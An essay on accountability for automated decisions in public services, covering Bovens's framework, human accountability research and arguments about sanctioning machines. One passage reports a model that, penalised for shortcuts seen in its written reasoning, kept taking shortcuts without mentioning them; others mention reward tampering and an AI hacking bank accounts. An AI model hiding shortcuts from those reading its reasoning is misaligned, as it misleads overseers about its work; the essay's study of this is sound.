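# Accountability for decisions made by automated systems

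## What an automated decision is and what accountability requires

Government agencies and companies use software to help decide who gets a benefit, a loan or a job interview, and who is investigated for fraud. An automated decision system is software that makes such a decision, or produces the score or recommendation that largely determines it. Florida, Texas and California use software to apply welfare eligibility rules. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses software to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. Busuioc (2020) pointed out in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* that public-sector software more often advises an official than decides alone. European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions made entirely by software. A participant in *Fault Lines* (2026), an interview study of the British public sector,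 thought that AI should not yet make decisions about benefit payments or claims.

People subject to automated decisions tend to want reasons, a chance to object, and someone who has to answer for a wrong decision, just as they would if an official had decided. How much of this they can get depends partly on the kind of software.

### One office, three kinds of software

A hypothetical housing-support office pays part of the rent for tenants at risk of losing their homes. In the first version of this example, staff write the rules and a programmer turns them into code. The office pays if household income is below a limit, rent takes more than 40 per cent of that income, and the tenant has lived in the district for a year. Every refusal can be traced to a line that a person wrote. Such rules can still do harm. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and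 colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that denies benefits after six months of continuous unemployment, which may shut out women on maternity leave although it doesn't mention sex. Programmers can also mistranslate the policy, which is typically how the American eligibility platforms went wrong.

In the second version, the office stops writing rules and instead trains a model on, say, 20,000 applications that its staff decided over the past ten years. Each application is a case, and the recorded facts about it (income, rent, children, past arrears) are its features. The answer the model has to predict is the label, which here is the caseworker's decision to pay or refuse. The office could instead have used a later outcome as the label, such as whether the tenant lost the home. Training starts with arbitrary weights on the features. A program predicts the label for every case, compares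 the prediction with the actual label, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this until the predictions stop improving. Whether arrears matter, and how much, is therefore learned from the old files rather than set by anyone at the office. The office then tests the model on cases that it kept out of the training.

For a new tenant, the model produces a score between 0 and 1. If the scores are reliable, a score of 0.3 means that caseworkers paid about three in ten past applicants with similar files. To turn the score into a decision, someone has to pick a threshold above which the office pays. Google's teaching page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* uses the example of a spam filter, whose designer has to choose how likely a message must be to be spam before the filter moves it out of the inbox.

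The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose the label is correct and wrongly refusing a tenant does four times the harm of wrongly paying one. At a score of p, the expected harm is (1 − p) × 1 from paying and p × 4 from refusing, so the office should pay whenever p is above 1/5. That means it should pay the tenant with a score of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, which treats the two mistakes as equally bad, the office would refuse that tenant even though the model is the same. Choosing the threshold is therefore a housing policy decision, even if a programmer makes it and nobody records it.

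Some of these models are easier to interpret than others. If a model uses a short list of weights, as Allegheny's does, an expert can see what raises or lowers a score. Even the engineers can't see this in a large neural network, so auditors have to run test cases and examine the outputs.

Most decision models also stay the same after training until someone retrains them, however many people appeal in the meantime. Some systems keep adjusting their weights as new cases arrive, which makes it harder to say who made the current version. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) quotes an AI researcher who wondered whether a developer who set only the initial parameters is still accountable after the model has spent six months learning from new data.

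The third version of the office uses an AI agent, which is a large language model (a system that can read and write ordinary text) with access to other software. It reads the application, asks the tenant for missing payslips, looks up the tenancy in a register, emails the landlord, assesses the information and writes the decision letter. An outside company trained the model on general material, and the office guides it with written instructions. Estonia is moving its government chatbot, Bürokratt, in this direction so that it can look up information in state databases and eventually coordinate different agencies' AI agents.

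Rystrøm and colleagues argue that oversight of an agent has to cover its whole course of action, not just one output, and that much of it has to happen while the system is running. For example, a letter that looks correct may be based on a register entry for the wrong flat. They also found that researchers often fail to distinguish between types of AI system. Of 91 highly cited papers on AI in government, 31 per cent motivated their work with one type of system but studied another, and 41 per cent drew broader conclusions than the system they studied could support.

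### Bovens's definition

"Accountability" is a loose word. One review of 217 articles about non-governmental organisations found 113 different conceptions of it. Most research on algorithms uses a narrow definition from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens. He treats accountability as a relationship between two parties, an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify what it did, the forum can question it and judge its answers, and the actor may then face consequences. The actor can be an official or an organisation. The forum can be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist, but it must be a specific person or body, so general publicity does not count.

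Scholars disagree about whether the last element, consequences, is necessary. Some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens holds that without the possibility of a sanction the actor is only sharing information. The possibility is enough, so a forum that clears an official has still held that official to account. He still chose the word "consequences" over "sanctions", because many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone but still get people redress, and because forums sometimes approve of what they find. The consequences he describes range from fines to a ruined reputation and include the forum's power to block or amend a decision. That breadth matters for software because an appeal panel can amend a machine's decision as readily as a clerk's, even if nobody is penalized.

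Maranke Wieringa (2020), in *What to account for when accounting for algorithms*, applied this scheme to algorithms in a review that narrowed 242 articles to 93. Her definition, quoted in Poechhacker and Kacianka's *Algorithmic Accountability in Context* (2021), keeps Bovens's structure but includes more parties. Developers, decision-makers and users all have to answer for their own conduct, at different stages of the system's life and to different forums, and a forum may want an account of one part of the system or of the whole. Their accounts concern the software, which is not itself an accountable party. In the housing office's second version, a vendor might answer for the training, the director for the threshold and a caseworker for following the score. Each account could sound reasonable alone even if the three choices together deny payment to people who should have received it, so a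 forum has good reason to insist on an account of the whole.

### A refusal before a tribunal

Suppose the office refuses a tenant, who appeals to a tribunal. Software can supply part of the explanation. The rule-based system can print the condition that the tenant failed to meet. The trained model can report the features, the score and the threshold. If the model is too complex to read, engineers can build a simpler one that imitates it, but Busuioc warns that the imitation is an approximation and may use different variables. The agent can write fluent reasons, but these may not reflect the actual basis of the decision, so a log of what the agent opened and sent is probably better evidence.

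Records of this sort still fall short of a justification. The tribunal will want to know why arrears from six years ago should count against this tenant, and "caseworkers used to refuse people like that" describes the files without defending the practice. Somebody at the office has to do that. If a caseworker signed off on the score, somebody must also explain what the caseworker did with it. The quality of these answers matters a good deal. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) treats explanations in public benefits as legal instruments because review and appeal depend on them.

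Automated systems can also be questioned to some extent. Staff can rerun the first two systems with one fact changed, and an agent can answer questions itself. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) take this furthest by proposing software that is itself a party to accountability. In their invented earthquake-relief mission, a supply robot arrives hours late because of an unmapped obstacle. The human operator asks why it didn't request a new aerial survey. The robot cites a rule that allows a survey only if the map is at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The operator lowers the minimum age to one hour. The system improves without anyone being punished, which Cranefield and Oren consider a large part of the point of accountability.

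They are right that the housing office could improve its agent through much the same exchange. But in their story, the operator also postpones maintenance on the mapping drones, several drones stop working, and a supervisor finds that the operator should have consulted a technician first. The inquiry, which had concerned a faulty rule, now concerns a human being's failure of care.

A tribunal can find a refusal unlawful whoever or whatever produced it, but it can fault conduct only if some party had a duty and failed to meet it. Nguyen and colleagues treat being accountable as a status, like being a company director, that institutions confer on those they expect to justify themselves, submit to judgement and face consequences. By that reasoning, an automated agent would not become accountable just by giving good answers, just as a person does not become a director through expertise alone.

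Cranefield and Oren summarise research on public services that distinguishes four remedies: putting the error right, compensating the victim, sanctioning whoever was responsible, and making sure that the error does not happen again. The office can put the error right by reversing the refusal, and it can try to prevent another by changing the software, for example by lowering the threshold, retraining the model or rewriting the agent's instructions. Compensation has to come from someone who can pay. A sanction, meaning a penalty for wrongdoing, requires someone with something to lose, which for now means the office, its staff or its vendor. Cranefield and Oren do think that a software agent could have reason to avoid sanctions if it takes them into account when planning.

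### Cause, blame, liability and transparency

People often use "accountable" for four other things, and arguments about automated decisions go wrong when they slide from one to another.

A person can help cause an event without having to answer for it. The political scientist Melvin Dubnick gives the example of a bus passenger who passes up the empty seat between two strangers, who then start talking and eventually marry. The passenger helped bring about the marriage, but nobody will ever demand an account of it. A caseworker who refused a tenant ten years ago is in a similar position. That refusal helped set a weight that an automated system now uses to reject other people's applications, but no tribunal is likely to summon the caseworker over it.

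A person can be accountable for a decision without being morally to blame for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most analyses of moral responsibility require that a person contributed causally to the outcome, could have known what might follow, and acted freely. Suppose a minister's department wrongly refuses a benefit because of a mistake by a junior official she has never met. It would be unfair to blame her for a mistake she could not have known about, but she still has to explain it to parliament and perhaps resign. The same distinction applies to the claim that learning machines open a "responsibility gap", a situation in which a harm calls for someone to be responsible and no one fairly can be. Even if no one can fairly be blamed for the harm, someone can still be required to answer for it.

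Liability is a legal duty to pay for a harm or repair it. If the housing office settles the tenant's claim through its insurer without admitting fault or explaining how the refusal came about, it has met a liability but has not given an account. An ombudsman's inquiry can produce a full explanation without an order to pay.

Transparency is the concept people most often mistake for accountability. If the office published its code, weights and threshold but no one was entitled to question the director about them, it would be transparent but unaccountable. Bovens calls open government a prerequisite for accountability because it gives forums information to work with, and *Transparent to whom* (2018) concludes that no one can hold algorithms to account without a critical audience. The political scientist Jonathan Fox argues that published information alone provides neither clear transparency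 nor accountability. The capacity to demand answers adds a soft form of accountability, and the hard form requires the power to sanction or compensate. The philosopher Deborah Johnson argues that the debate about algorithms has focused on their opacity and so relies on too narrow an idea of accountability. This seems right, since a tenant who cannot read the model but can make the director defend it before a tribunal is arguably better placed than one who has every weight but no forum in which to challenge the model.

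Three questions remain about systems like the office's. Can they be held to account in the way that human decision-makers are in practice? How far does a model trained on an institution's past decisions repeat that institution's history? When nobody can punish the model or easily correct it, is anyone still responsible for what it does?

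## How human decision-makers are held to account

If a caseworker at the housing office had refused the tenant without software, the tenant could have asked for reasons and appealed. The caseworker's manager could have reviewed the file. In a serious enough case, the office could have dismissed the caseworker, or a prosecutor could have brought charges. Officials, judges and company managers work under a mixture of these arrangements. How often people use them varies a great deal, as does the chance that the person who made the mistake faces consequences.

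### Reasons, appeals and discipline

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that New York had to give welfare recipients a hearing before cutting off their payments, and that whoever decided the case had to state the reasons and the evidence. English common law imposes no general duty to give reasons, but statutes impose one on many agencies and tribunals. Reasons are of great practical use to claimants, who can otherwise do little except apply again. A tenant who knows that the office wanted proof of residence, for example, can produce the lease.

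An appeal passes the decision to someone else. Some appeal bodies decide the whole case again from the start. Others check only for legal errors and, if they find one, send the case back to the agency, which may refuse again with better reasons.

Supervision covers far more decisions than appeals do because it doesn't depend on anyone complaining. In *Over-Accountability*, Gersen and Stephenson (2014) treat it as an answer to the agency problem, which arises when people can't fully observe or control those who act for them. They see this problem between legislators and their staff, between the Supreme Court and lower courts, and between virtually any supervisor and subordinate. The usual remedies are elections, oversight and performance reviews, though, as their title suggests, they worry that these can be excessive.

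How decision-makers are disciplined depends heavily on the post they hold. A company can dismiss a manager after one bad year. US federal judges hold office for life unless Congress impeaches and removes them, and between 1789 and 2024 the Senate removed eight. Criminal penalties are mostly for dishonesty. In 2011 a federal court sentenced Mark Ciavarella, a Pennsylvania judge, to 28 years in prison for crimes connected with money he had taken from the builder of a private detention centre to which he sent children. An honest mistake seldom leads to prosecution. It also seldom leads to personal liability, partly because courts have decided that it shouldn't.

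### Immunity from lawsuits

A litigant generally can't sue an American judge for damages over a judicial act, even a malicious one. In 1971 an Indiana judge, Harold Stump, approved a mother's petition to have her 15-year-old daughter sterilised. He held no hearing and appointed nobody to represent the girl, who believed the surgeons were removing her appendix. She sued after she married and discovered why she could not conceive. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978) the Supreme Court held that the judge was immune, because approving a petition is a judicial act and he had not clearly lacked all jurisdiction. That year the Court extended similar protection to officials who hear cases inside federal agencies. The justification is that judges who expect a lawsuit from every losing party will decide timidly, and that appeals exist to correct their errors.

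Most other US officials have qualified immunity. Under *Harlow v. Fitzgerald* (1982), an official performing a discretionary function is liable for damages only if they violated a clearly established right that a reasonable person would have known about. Courts therefore consider whether the official violated a right and whether earlier cases had made that right clear enough. Since 2009, judges have been allowed to address the second question first. If they find no sufficiently similar precedent, they can dismiss the claim without deciding whether the conduct was lawful, so the next official who does the same thing may also be immune. In 2019, a federal appeals court gave qualified immunity to police officers in Fresno, California, who were accused of stealing more than $200,000 in cash and rare coins during a search. The judges thought the alleged theft was morally wrong but found no clearly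 established law that it violated the Fourth Amendment.

These immunities protect individuals from paying damages, but they don't prevent a court from quashing an unlawful decision or ordering an agency to stop. When a plaintiff does win damages against an American official, the employer usually pays.

An appeal can correct a decision, but it usually has little effect on the person who made it. A judge keeps the same salary after an appeal court reverses a ruling, and a caseworker may never learn that a tribunal overturned a refusal unless a manager tells them. Frequent reversals can damage a decision-maker's reputation or chances of promotion, but that harm is small compared with the months a tenant can spend waiting for an appeal, and people who give up without appealing get no remedy at all.

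### Whether expecting to answer improves judgement

If sanctions are this rare, accountability depends heavily on whether people decide more carefully when they might have to explain themselves. Psychologists have run many experiments on this. Aleksovska and colleagues (2019) counted 266 in a review of work published up to 2016. In a typical experiment, the researcher tells some participants that they will have to justify their answers and others that they won't, then compares the two groups.

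*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the research and found that accountability could reduce a bias, have no effect on it or make it worse. Accountability was most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking when people learned of it before forming an opinion and did not know the views of the audience they would answer to. It also helped if the audience was well informed, had a legitimate reason to ask, and cared about accuracy and about how people had reached their decision.

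It matters a good deal when people learn that they will be held to account. In an experiment that Philip Tetlock published in 1983, participants read the evidence in a murder case and tended to give too much weight to whatever came first. Those who knew beforehand that they would have to justify their verdict largely avoided this, but those who found out only after reading the evidence did not.

People usually take the easiest way to satisfy whoever questions their decisions. A caseworker who knows that the manager dislikes generous decisions can refuse more tenants, and one who has already refused a tenant can look for arguments that support the refusal. A caseworker has reason to look for weak points in their own view before somebody else does only if they don't know what the manager prefers and haven't yet made the decision.

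Studies of people under less favourable conditions fit this account. Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, put staff from several advertising agencies into a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answered to, even when other information was more accurate. In a 2021 study described by the Mendoza School of Business at the University of Notre Dame, managers who began with little accountability and favoured a friend continued to do so after accountability increased. Those who had suppressed the bias under scrutiny tended to reverse their decisions once the scrutiny eased. In Markman and Tetlock's *'I couldn't have known'* (2000), participants who had to answer for a stock investment that had gone wrong for unforeseeable reasons were especially likely to make excuses and deny responsibility.

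Lerner and Tetlock found that accountability helps mainly when people make mistakes through inattention. It can't supply knowledge they lack, and it can strengthen a bias if the biased choice is easier to defend. In some experiments, accountable people gave more weight to irrelevant details, perhaps because ignoring any of the material looked careless. A caseworker who expects an audit might give weight to a tenant's six-year-old arrears for the same reason. Tetlock said in an interview with Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement and that the useful ones take careful design.

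The standard people are judged by also matters. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, compare judging intelligence analysts on their methods with judging them on whether their forecasts come true. Judging by outcomes can punish bad luck and encourages manipulation. When the food company H. J. Heinz paid division managers bonuses only if earnings rose on the previous year, the managers produced steady growth by shifting the dates of shipments and paying for services in advance. Judging by method can lead staff to put their effort into looking rigorous. Tetlock and Mellers think a mixture may work better than either alone.

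They also point out that pressure can change which mistakes people make without reducing the number. Their example is three forecasters who are equally good at telling countries that are building nuclear weapons from countries that aren't. One accepts many false alarms to avoid a single miss, and so raises the alarm more often than the others. The housing office could produce the same effect by criticising caseworkers for wrong payments but never for wrong refusals. The caseworkers would demand more proof from everyone but would be no better at recognising who needs the money.

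### Answering for a decision made with a machine

Most of this research involved people making judgments unaided. The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues used a simulated flight task to study automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. In the task, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report for NASA, students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched four gauges and pressed buttons as they passed points on a map. Some also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told them that the aid sometimes made mistakes but the instruments never did.

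In one experiment with 80 students, some worked with an aid that gave no signal during six events that called for a response. They missed 2.44 of the six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid. The aid also gave six wrong instructions that the instruments contradicted, and students followed 3.92 of them on average. The aided group still gave more correct responses overall, about 89 out of 100 compared with 84.

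Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick added accountability to this kind of task in an experiment published in 2000. They told some students that they would later have to justify one of four things: their overall performance, the accuracy of their decisions, their speed, or how well they tracked the target. Other students did not have to justify anything. Students who were accountable for overall performance or accuracy missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions. Accountability for speed or tracking did not have this benefit. Making office staff answer for the number of files they close each day therefore probably won't make them check the software's advice more carefully.

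Later results are mixed. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a simulated combat task in which 52 students identified targets with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. The worse aid led to more errors, but not among students who were accountable for their performance. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, told half of 40 participants that they would be interviewed after playing a computer game with an automated partner. The groups differed on three of eleven measures: the resources they shared and the two players' scores. They did not differ significantly in how ready they felt to justify their choices, so it is hard to be sure that accountability caused the other differences.

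The effect is less clear still among professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulated cockpit and found that imposing accountability made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance did check the automation more, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Trained pilots may also already feel so accountable that an experimenter can add little. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) cites an experiment from the previous year in which the pressure of responsibility overrode logical reasoning and made people worse at judging when to rely on an AI's advice. Skitka's experiment shows that the right kind of accountability can reduce automation bias, at least among students over a short session, but it is weaker evidence about an official who has followed the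 same system's advice for five years.

### Asylum decisions in the United States

Asylum adjudication offers a much larger test. In *Refugee Roulette*, Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007) analysed government records from every level of the American system. The records covered 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers, who interview applicants, and 140,000 by 225 immigration judges, who hear cases in court. They also covered 126,000 decisions by the Board of Immigration Appeals and 4,215 by the federal courts of appeals.

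*Refugee Roulette* drew attention for the large differences it found between cities, such as those reported in Reason's *Oh, to Be Chinese in Orlando*, which put the asylum success rate at 54 per cent in San Francisco and 12 per cent in Atlanta, against 40 per cent nationally. Some of that gap could reflect different mixes of applicants. Comparing adjudicators in the same building who decided claims from the same country is more telling, because clerks assigned the cases at random. In the Miami immigration court, a Colombian applicant had a 5 per cent chance of success before one judge and an 88 per cent chance before another. In one regional asylum office, some officers granted asylum to no Chinese applicants and others to as many as 68 per cent. Six in ten officers there had grant rates for Chinese applicants that differed from the regional average by more than 50 per cent of that average.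 If the average were 40 per cent, those officers would have granted fewer than 20 per cent of claims or more than 60 per cent.

Grant rates also varied widely with the judge's gender and previous career, and with the quality of the applicant's lawyer. These differences show that many applicants would have received the opposite decision from another judge in the same office, though not which judges were right.

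These judges had to explain their decisions, and the losing side could appeal. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues blamed part of the problem on weakening review by the Board, and they recommended better training and stronger, more independent appeals. Better appeals would probably help, but much of the disparity may remain. Two judges can think hard about an applicant who gets dates wrong and still disagree about whether the applicant is lying. An appeal body that defers to the trial judge on such questions may uphold both decisions.

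In *Refugee Roulette in an Administrative Law Context*, Margaret Taylor compared the disparities in asylum decisions with similar ones at other agencies and saw nothing new in the pattern. The immigration scholar Stephen Legomsky, in a reply described in Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*, warned against drastic remedies and thought the country might have to tolerate some inconsistency. His caution is understandable, because the surest way to make judges agree is to threaten those who stray from the average, which would give them a reason to focus on the average instead of the applicant's case.

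*Lives in the Balance*, a later book by the same researchers as *Refugee Roulette*, examined a further set of records covering 383,000 asylum-office cases over fourteen years, according to Temple Law School's *Ramji-Nogales Publishes Asylum Adjudication Study*. Other researchers used machine learning on immigration court records and reported in *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions* that they could predict final outcomes early in a case, which they saw as a further threat to equal treatment.

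### Before the decision and after it

Anticipated accountability works when people expect, while deciding, that they may have to explain the decision later. A caseworker who has to write reasons for a refusal may find that the file doesn't support it. Random checks by a supervisor can also help, provided that the caseworker can't guess what the supervisor wants to see. The threat of dismissal or prosecution probably deters bribery and gross neglect, but it can also make people timid, which is the danger that courts cite when they grant judges immunity. All of these measures help only if the person deciding knows about the later questioning, cares about it and can respond by taking more trouble.

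Retrospective accountability applies after a decision is made and can take the form of an inquiry into the facts, a reversal, compensation, or the removal of the person responsible. An inquiry that starts late does little to improve the original judgement and may make the decision-maker less willing to change position. It can still affect the next decision if colleagues learn of it, so dismissing one official can warn others.

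Reversal and compensation require much less of the person who made the decision. A tribunal can restore a tenant's rent payments, and the office can pay what it owes, even if the caseworker has retired, feels no regret or never learns that the refusal was wrong.

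## Whether a machine can be sanctioned

A sanction serves several purposes at once, and some of them require much more of the recipient than others. Suppose an inquiry finds that a caseworker at a housing office refused dozens of tenants because of their nationality, and the office dismisses her. She can't refuse anyone else, her colleagues have been warned, the tenants know that the office thinks she did wrong, and many people would say she got what she deserved. If the office's trained model had made the refusals instead, the office could delete or retrain it, but this might not achieve all the same things.

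### What sanctions are for

Incapacitation means making it impossible for a wrongdoer to offend again, and it is easier with software than with people. The office can switch off a model in a minute, without weighing the loss of liberty or the harm to a family that imprisoning a person involves. The main difficulty is that the vendor may have supplied copies of the model to forty other offices. Reform, which means changing wrongdoers so that they behave better, is also possible. Engineers can retrain a model, though retraining doesn't always work as intended.

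Deterrence works by making someone expect a penalty, and the office's trained model has no expectations. It applies its weights to the tenant's file and would produce the same score even if the office planned to delete it the next morning. The threat of deletion might deter the vendor, which could lose other customers, but it would not deter the model. An AI agent that plans ahead is a harder case because, as Cranefield and Oren suggested, it could take a sanction into account.

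Condemnation is a public statement that someone did wrong. A tribunal can call the model's refusals discriminatory, and the tenants may value that finding, but most people would take it as criticism of the office for using the model. Software can't pay compensation unless the law lets it own money.

Retribution, or desert, is the purpose of punishment that fits machines worst. On this view, wrongdoers should lose something because they are to blame, and in proportion to their blame, whether or not any good comes of it. Canato (2025) argues in *Collective Risk Allocation and Restorative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that retribution, deterrence and rehabilitation all presuppose a moral agent who can act intentionally and understand the consequences. That is right about retribution but probably too strong for deterrence and rehabilitation. Deterrence needs only an agent that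 can predict a penalty and avoid it, and a retrained model can stop making an error without understanding anything.

### Sparrow's argument

The best-known argument against punishing machines concerns weapons. Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asks whom to try for the crime. He thinks that neither the programmers nor the commanding officer could fairly answer for a choice they did not control. That leaves the machine, which he rules out as follows:

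1. To hold an agent morally responsible is to treat it as a proper object of blame or praise, and so of punishment or reward.
2. We can therefore hold a machine responsible only if we can at least imagine punishing it.
3. Punishment has to make whoever receives it suffer.
4. The suffering must be of a kind that moves us, as a human being's does.
5. No machine in the foreseeable future will suffer like that, so we can't hold machines responsible for what they do.

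The second step requires only that we can conceive of punishing a machine, even if we could not carry the punishment out. A murderer who escapes abroad is still guilty, because we know what it would mean to punish him. Sparrow considers docking a machine's wages, restricting its movements, damaging it or destroying it. These might satisfy a desire for revenge, but he doubts that the machine would suffer. A grieving relative would not accept that a robot was "suffering" because its gears needed oil. Sparrow also requires that, if we later found the machine innocent, we would feel that we had done it a serious wrong and owed it something in return. A machine that met this requirement would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a human would still put a person at risk.

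The argument depends mostly on its third step, which Sparrow defends only in a note. He says there that desert seems to require suffering, that deterrence also suggests it, and that education and rehabilitation may or may not require it. Someone who thinks punishment is meant to change behaviour therefore has little reason to accept the step.

Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers suggests that a machine would need understanding, as well as the capacity to suffer, before it could be punished. Children can suffer, but he thinks it inappropriate to punish them for what they do in war, because they can't understand its full moral significance or connect the punishment with the crime. By that standard, evidence that a future AI system could suffer would not be enough to show that it was punishable.

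### Discipline without suffering

Maciej Zając, in *Punishing Robots*, accepts that programmers and commanders may have too little control over a truly autonomous weapon to be responsible for it. But he objects to the assumption that disciplining a machine has to resemble disciplining a human. Switching a weapon off incapacitates it, and reprogramming or retraining reforms it. Deterring humans depends on unpleasant experiences, but Zając thinks the prospect of failing at its goal could deter a machine.

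Zając illustrates this with orders to a robot that has to clear armed opponents out of a house. If the order forbids killing any unarmed person, a robot that understands it and has no other aim will never choose to kill one. He calls this prevention, and thinks it better than deterrence. If the order instead allows up to three such deaths, the robot has a reason to avoid each one, because it may need the allowance later. In a third version, the commander will declare the mission a failure with 90 per cent probability if any unarmed person dies. Killing an unarmed person would then leave the robot at most a 10 per cent chance of success, so it would consider doing so only if its chance of succeeding otherwise were below 10 per cent.

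Zając points out a flaw in the order with the allowance. A robot that reaches the last of four rooms without having killed anyone could throw in grenades and kill three civilians without jeopardizing its mission, so he wants humans to keep supervising and resetting the orders. A similar rule might allow the housing office's agent twenty wrongful refusals a month, and it would stop restraining the agent near the end of a month with few of them. He also mentions that a machine might tamper with its own reward, though he did not expect this to be a serious danger in the systems he had in mind.

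If discipline of this kind works, it serves every purpose of punishment except retribution, and Zając doubts that retribution is worth much without the others. States often give up retribution for something they value more, as the Allies did when they granted immunity to Emperor Hirohito. He thinks it would be a mistake to reject a weapon that saved soldiers' lives because nobody could make it suffer.

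This is a good reply to anyone who values punishment for its results. It is less clear that the orders involve sanctions at all, because the threatened failure is a condition the commander wrote into the task and could have written differently. Zając himself says that the people who draft a machine's rules would be to blame for disproportionate actions. His argument also requires a machine that pursues a goal and plans around obstacles. It may apply to the housing office's agent, but not to the trained model, which has no mission.

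In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, Zac Cogley argues that a machine could deserve blame without being able to feel pain. He imagines a future robot with "machine guilt", which means it can represent an action as wrong, register how serious the wrong was, and revise its assessment of similar actions as a result. Cogley holds that blame marks an act as wrong and invites the wrongdoer to acknowledge it. He argues that a robot with machine guilt could respond to blame in the right way, at least within its own line of work.

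Cogley concedes that treatment which does no harm may, by definition, not count as punishment. He therefore uses "punishment*" to mean disabling or destroying a robot in a way that expresses condemnation. He argues that whether we have reason to do this depends on why we punish people. If we do it to deter, to educate, to restore trust or to condemn, then punishing* robots could serve those purposes too. If the only thing missing is the satisfaction of hurting the offender, he thinks that should make us question how we treat human beings.

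The conditional seems right, but Cogley also weakens much of the case for punishing* robots by allowing that engineers could instead build a robot that revised its assessments as soon as somebody told it that it had done wrong. Nobody would then need to disable anything. Human beings often carry on after someone tells them they are wrong, which is a large part of why institutions threaten them with sanctions.

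### Whether retraining is a sanction

A training penalty is probably the closest thing to a sanction that developers routinely apply to a model. In reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), a program scores each of the model's attempts and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more common. A penalty is a deduction from the score.

Training penalties change a model's behaviour, but they don't depend on the model having done wrong. Developers can penalise a model for refusals in thousands of invented cases before it has decided anything about a real tenant. This doesn't wrong the model, whereas disciplining a caseworker for refusals she had never made would be unjust. And if the government raises the income limit for housing support, the office has to retrain a model that was working properly the day before. A caseworker who had to take a course after such a change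 wouldn't think of it as a punishment. It is also hard to say who a training penalty harms, since training replaces one set of weights with another and there is no reason to think that the new model is worse off than the old one.

Sanctions and training penalties share a weakness because both respond only to what somebody can observe. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which the company accidentally exposed a model's written reasoning to a penalty for taking shortcuts. The shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

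Anyone who judged that model by its written reasoning would have overestimated its improvement. The managers at Heinz who moved shipment dates to protect their bonuses produced misleading figures in much the same way. An investigator could ask those managers what they were trying to hide and blame them for it. The remedy for the model is to change its training, and any blame would have to fall on people who knew about the problem and did nothing.

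### The wish to punish

People may want to punish a machine even if there is no good reason to. In 2018, a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Afterwards, people in a city near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, apparently in retaliation.

John Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), predicts more frustration of this sort. People who suffer harm tend to look for a culpable wrongdoer, and they tend to punish according to desert even if they say they favour deterrence. He expects robots to cause more harm as they do more. Robots lack the mental capacities that culpability requires, and their makers will often have neither intended the harm nor been reckless about it. Even if the makers deserve some blame, it may be divided among a large team and be far less than the gravity of the harm would suggest. Danaher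 calls this a retribution gap, in which people want to punish someone but no one deserves it.

Danaher separates this retribution gap from a gap in compensation, which he thinks is fairly easy to close. A legislature can make a company pay without proof of fault, or set up an insurance fund, but it can't create a wrongdoer who deserves punishment. Unlike Sparrow, Danaher doesn't argue against using robots. A strict believer in retribution could accept the gap, since nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. Danaher is more concerned that people whose wish to punish goes unsatisfied might punish a scapegoat, or lose confidence in courts that find no one to convict. They might also become more willing to consider alternatives to retribution, which he presents as an opportunity for its critics.

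One way to close the gap would be to hold senior managers responsible for their company's robots, as armies do with commanders. Danaher warns that this can punish people who don't deserve it, and cites the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom the United States executed for his troops' crimes although he allegedly did not know about them. Another way would be to let people blame the robot. Danaher objects that this would only trick them into thinking they had found a proper target, and that companies might design humanlike robots to attract blame that belongs to the company. Kraaijeveld, in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020), instead challenges the gap itself, arguing that the intuitions behind it don't deserve the authority that Danaher's argument gives them.

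Experiments confirm that many people blame machines. In one that Cogley describes, people played an object-finding game while a robot called Robovie kept score. However many items they found, the robot insisted that they had found only five and had therefore lost. Afterwards, 65 per cent held Robovie accountable to some degree, whereas none held a vending machine accountable. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants read about a user who asked an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking into bank accounts. They gave the AI an average blame rating of 78.4 and the user 45.

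Blaming a machine differs slightly from wanting to punish it. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2020) asked 3,315 US residents about both. Each participant read about an AI program, a robot or a human that caused harm in medicine or war. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average wish to punish was 1.42 for the machines and 2.41 for the humans. Participants rated the machines' awareness of what they were doing at 0.54.

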